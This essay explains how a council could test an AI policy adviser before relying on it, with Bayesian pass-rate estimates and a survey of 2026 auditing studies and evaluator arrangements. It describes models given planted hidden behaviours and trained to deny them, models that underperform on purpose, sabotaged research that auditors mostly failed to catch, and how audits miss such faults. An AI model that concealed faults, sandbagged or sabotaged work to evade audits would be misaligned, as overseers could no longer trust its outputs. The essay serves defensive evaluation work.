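The first kind of paired item presents the same brief twice, once from a councillor who wants a bypass and once from one who opposes it, and the recommendation should not change. In the second kind, the writers alter a decisive fact, such as the chance of a flood, so that a different option becomes better. A system that rarely changes its recommendation would do well on the first kind and badly on the second. Some items are conversations in which an official argues back for several turns. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

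For the last part, the writers take good policy arguments and insert one flaw in each, such as a saving counted twice. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a way to do this on a larger scale. Language models proposed 25 errors for a research paper and rated each one as easy, medium or hard to find. The researchers then removed duplicates and errors that a reader could hardly have found in the time available. The council keeps the ratings, because finding 28 easy flaws means much less than finding 28 hard ones.

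The 40 arguments without a planted flaw help show whether a system objects to everything. In the *CrossAudit* trial, an AI auditor blocked all ten pieces of work that had no planted defect, but many of its objections were literally correct, so the work was not entirely free of defects. The council's experts should check the 40 arguments for accidental flaws before the test, or the system may be penalised for correct objections.

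### Keeping the system out of the scoring

Neither the system under test nor any other model from the same developer chooses questions, marks memos or summarises results, because related models tend to share mistakes. Specialists mark the memos without knowing who wrote them. The council mixes in some memos by human analysts in the same format, and the marks on these also show how often its present advisers fail.

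Three memos for each of 150 briefs make 450 memos, which is a lot to read. An AI judge from another developer could read some of them, but it needs to follow the specialists' standards. Goldfarb and colleagues tested this on spotting bad sources. A judge that followed the experts' standards agreed with them at 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance. Two AI agents that wrote their own standards scored 0.03 and 0.30.

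### Testing the test

The pass marks are based on a guess about how unsound systems behave. A system that favoured one building firm might fail only on the few briefs where that firm stood to gain, and could still pass every part of the check. The council needs to know how often such a system would pass, and can find out by running the check on systems it knows to be faulty.

A separate team makes copies of the system and plants one fault in each. One copy prefers options that need large construction contracts, another ignores costs after the fifth year, and another agrees with whatever the mayor last said in public. The team can plant a fault by retraining the copy or, with less work, by giving it hidden instructions. It also alters other copies harmlessly, so that the examiners can't identify the faulty ones just by detecting an alteration. The examiners then run the whole check on every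 copy without knowing which ones are faulty.

This step is needed to interpret a pass, because until somebody has tried the check on both sound and faulty systems, nobody knows how much more often the sound ones pass.

Suppose the team makes 20 faulty copies and 20 without a planted fault. Sixteen of the faulty copies fail the check, and so do two of the others. The check therefore fails 80 percent of faulty systems and 10 percent of sound ones. If the council began with even odds that the real system was sound, then after a pass the chance is

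0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82 percent

because 90 percent of sound systems pass and 20 percent of faulty ones do. The likelihood ratio is 4.5. A failure would lower the chance to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11 percent. A council that had started out only 10 percent confident would end at 33 percent after a pass.

Twenty copies of each kind is a small sample. With 95 percent confidence, the true failure rate lies between 56 and 94 percent for faulty systems and between 1 and 32 percent for sound ones. If the true rates were 56 and 32 percent, the least favorable values in those ranges, a pass would raise the probability that a system is sound from 50 percent to only 61 percent. With 100 copies of each kind and the same observed failure rates, the same worst-case calculation would give 74 percent.

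Forty copies would write 18,000 memos on the sealed briefs alone, so an AI judge would have to do most of the marking while specialists checked a random sample. The council must then mark the real system the same way, or the rates will not apply to it.

The planting team also has to check that the planted fault shows in the copy's behaviour and that nothing else about the copy reveals it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests testing whether a program can tell the altered copy's written reasoning from the original's on ordinary questions. If the program is right only half the time, no better than guessing, the alteration has not changed the text in any obvious way.

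### What auditors have found so far

Researchers have already run experiments of this kind, and auditors often missed the fault. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. Two of the behaviours would damage policy advice. Some models subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and others were sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up.

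An AI investigator, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Runs that found the fault |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus records from an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus the best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied texts for the suspect model to continue | 58.0% |

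Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the fault. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51 percent of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. On the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess, the investigator succeeded in 22 percent of runs.

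For one model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator found the fault in one of 16 runs using ordinary conversation and in 15 of 16 using the best tool. Another hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. Conversation alone rarely uncovered it, because the investigator seldom thought to pose as one of those researchers. The council's paired items should therefore vary who is asking as well as what they want.

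Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted fault, so the experiment cannot provide a false alarm rate. Without one, a council cannot calculate how much evidence a pass provides. An earlier exercise by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in 2025 used models that underperformed on purpose. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors could not identify these models from their inputs and outputs alone.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that did measure false alarms and had worse results. A human researcher stood in for a hostile AI system. The researcher carried out ten research projects honestly, then repeated the work aiming for a false conclusion, which produced 12 sabotaged projects. Twenty-five auditors examined the records, with 90 minutes for each, help from AI systems and as much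 computing power as they wanted.

Given one sabotaged and one honest project, the human auditors would have rated the sabotaged one as more suspicious 59 percent of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. They fully identified an act of sabotage 17 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5.1, which could not run experiments, scored 73 and 32 percent on these two measures, but the samples were too small to be sure that it was better than the auditors.

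These figures show what a clean result from a real audit is worth. If the auditors had flagged every project that they thought at least 54 percent likely to be sabotaged, they would have caught 51 percent of the sabotaged ones and wrongly flagged 31 percent of the honest ones. An unflagged project would then move even odds of honesty to

0.69 / (0.69 + 0.49) ≈ 58 percent

The council's invented check does much better than this, and that result may be too optimistic. The council's task is easier in one respect, because it only has to decide whether the system is fit to use, not explain the fault. But it has to judge the system from a limited set of answers, while these auditors could read the full record of the work.

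A failed check is only weak evidence of a fault if faults are rare. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1 percent of projects were sabotaged, about 1.6 percent of the flagged projects would be sabotaged. A council that expects most systems on the market to be sound should investigate a failed check before concluding that the system is bad.

### Adding a second check

The council could commission a second team to write its own questions and run its own check. Suppose this check also fails 80 percent of faulty systems and 10 percent of sound ones. If its verdicts are independent of the first team's, faulty systems pass both checks 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time and sound ones 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent. If the council initially gave the system a 50 percent chance of being sound, passing both checks raises that to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.04), or about 95 percent.

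A second check adds nothing if it always gives the same verdict as the first. Real checks usually fall between always agreeing and making independent errors. In an experiment by Shenoy and colleagues, a single human auditor scored 21.9 percent for identifying sabotage, with half marks for partial answers, and the best answers from two auditors together scored 33.9 percent. Two auditors would have scored about 39 percent if their misses had been independent. Treating the scores as probabilities, which is only approximate, gives a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses.

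| Correlation between the two verdicts | Faulty systems pass both | Sound systems pass both | Chance of soundness after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 81% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 83.7% | 90% |
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 82% |

The council can measure this correlation by having both teams examine the same 40 copies. It should also ask the second team to plant some of the faults, because a team that both plants the faults and writes the questions will tend to look for the faults it has thought of.

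### Why real faults may be harder to find

The rates of 80 and 10 percent apply to planted faults. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour arises on its own, because they planted each behaviour deliberately through narrow training. Such training changes a small part of the model in ways that a tool can detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found this in models given various kinds of narrow training, including training to give bad medical or risky financial advice. A fault that arose over the whole of a model's training might leave no such trace.

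The choice of faults also affects the result. Discarding flaws nobody could find in the time available, as *DiscoveryAgent* sensibly did for its purpose, raises the measured detection rate. A fault that affects only one kind of question must be large for a small test to show it. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) simulated a model that was wrong 40 percent of the time on most questions and more often on one kind. Its audit confirmed the pattern in about 80 percent of simulations only when the error rate on that kind of question was at least 36 percentage points higher, and one set of questions required a difference of about 46 points.

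Some planted faults may instead be harder to find than real ones, because the researchers train the models to hide them, while a system that has merely picked up a bad habit has not been trained to hide it. But the council cannot count on real faults being easier to find. If its check caught only 40 percent of them instead of 80, a pass would raise the probability that the system is sound from 50 percent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent.

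### What the council may do after a pass

If the system passes, the officials can use the version they tested for the kinds of memo they listed at the start, on housing, buses and flood protection. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure test results are informative outside the settings of the test. If a minister asks the council for a view on schools, its officials need to test the system with new questions on schools before using it to answer.

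The pass expires when the supplier changes the model, its instructions or its tools. It should also expire after a year, because costs, laws and the region will have changed. During that year the council keeps scoring the system's forecasts as the outcomes become known, and has specialists check a random sample of memos. If they find serious failures more often than the pass mark implied, the council stops using the system until it has found out why.

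The council might want to rely on the system's warnings about its own work, such as "I am unsure about this cost estimate," but someone must first measure how well they predict failures. The sealed briefs provide too few failures for this, because a system that passed made at most four serious ones. The examiners therefore use 100 harder briefs, on which the system fails 30 times. Suppose it gave a warning in 18 of those 30 cases and in seven of the other 70. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. If a memo would otherwise have a 2 percent chance of a serious failure, a warning raises that chance to about 11 percent, and a specialist should read the memo. This assumes that the warnings are as informative on ordinary briefs as on hard ones.

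The examiners can also ask all 40 copies whether their reasoning is sound, then count how many copies with planted faults and how many sound copies say yes. If nearly all the copies in both groups say yes, the council ignores the general claim "my reasoning is sound". The models in *AuditBench* had learned to deny their faults, which is a reason to expect that result.

### Who could run it

Few councils have the staff for this. Two arrangements for outside scrutiny of AI developers took shape in 2026, and a council might hope one of them would do the work.

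In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that in early October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what these experts could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not ask to approve the full text.

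On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work on these terms. METR had six employees in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's first results came three weeks later, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wrote that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the argument on trust.

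METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that sometimes contradicts the company is more useful than one that never does. The review appeared in November, almost four months after 15 July.

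Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Accenture, has a weaker claim to independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators published an open letter against such commercial ties.

OpenAI's agreements with four assessors followed on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomes them but argues that they fall well short of the pledge. Apollo Research, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. None of the four assessors will examine whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

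Auditors in Illinois will have to examine that. The state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, these companies must hire an independent auditor every year, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough for its law to apply, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

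| | Embedded evaluators | Illinois audits |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary pledges of September 2026 | State law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| State of play in late 2026 | METR has published results on Anthropic, and OpenAI's pilots are beginning | No audits until 2028 |
| Subject | Topics that the company and evaluator agree on, such as a training run or a monitoring system | Whether the developer complies with the law, and its internal controls |
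| What the public sees | Reports with redactions | A summary and a redacted report |
| Who sees the full report | The company | The company, the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |

The law's advantages are that a company cannot withdraw when an audit becomes inconvenient and that officials can read the redacted evidence, as National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes. But an auditor can confirm that a developer followed its own safety framework without learning whether its model reasons well. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements, WTOP News reports. An auditor could partly answer that objection by fixing pass marks in advance. More laws may follow. By early December Amodei had published five elements he thinks AI legislation needs, according to Mowshowitz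 in *AI #197*.

With either arrangement, the council still wouldn't know whether to believe a memo about flood walls. Embedded evaluators could help with the hardest step, because some can work with a developer's unreleased models and training records, and could plant faults by retraining copies that outsiders never receive. For the other steps, several councils could share the cost of one check and have a university or a public audit office hold the questions. Each round would need new questions, because the supplier's computers will have processed the old ones.
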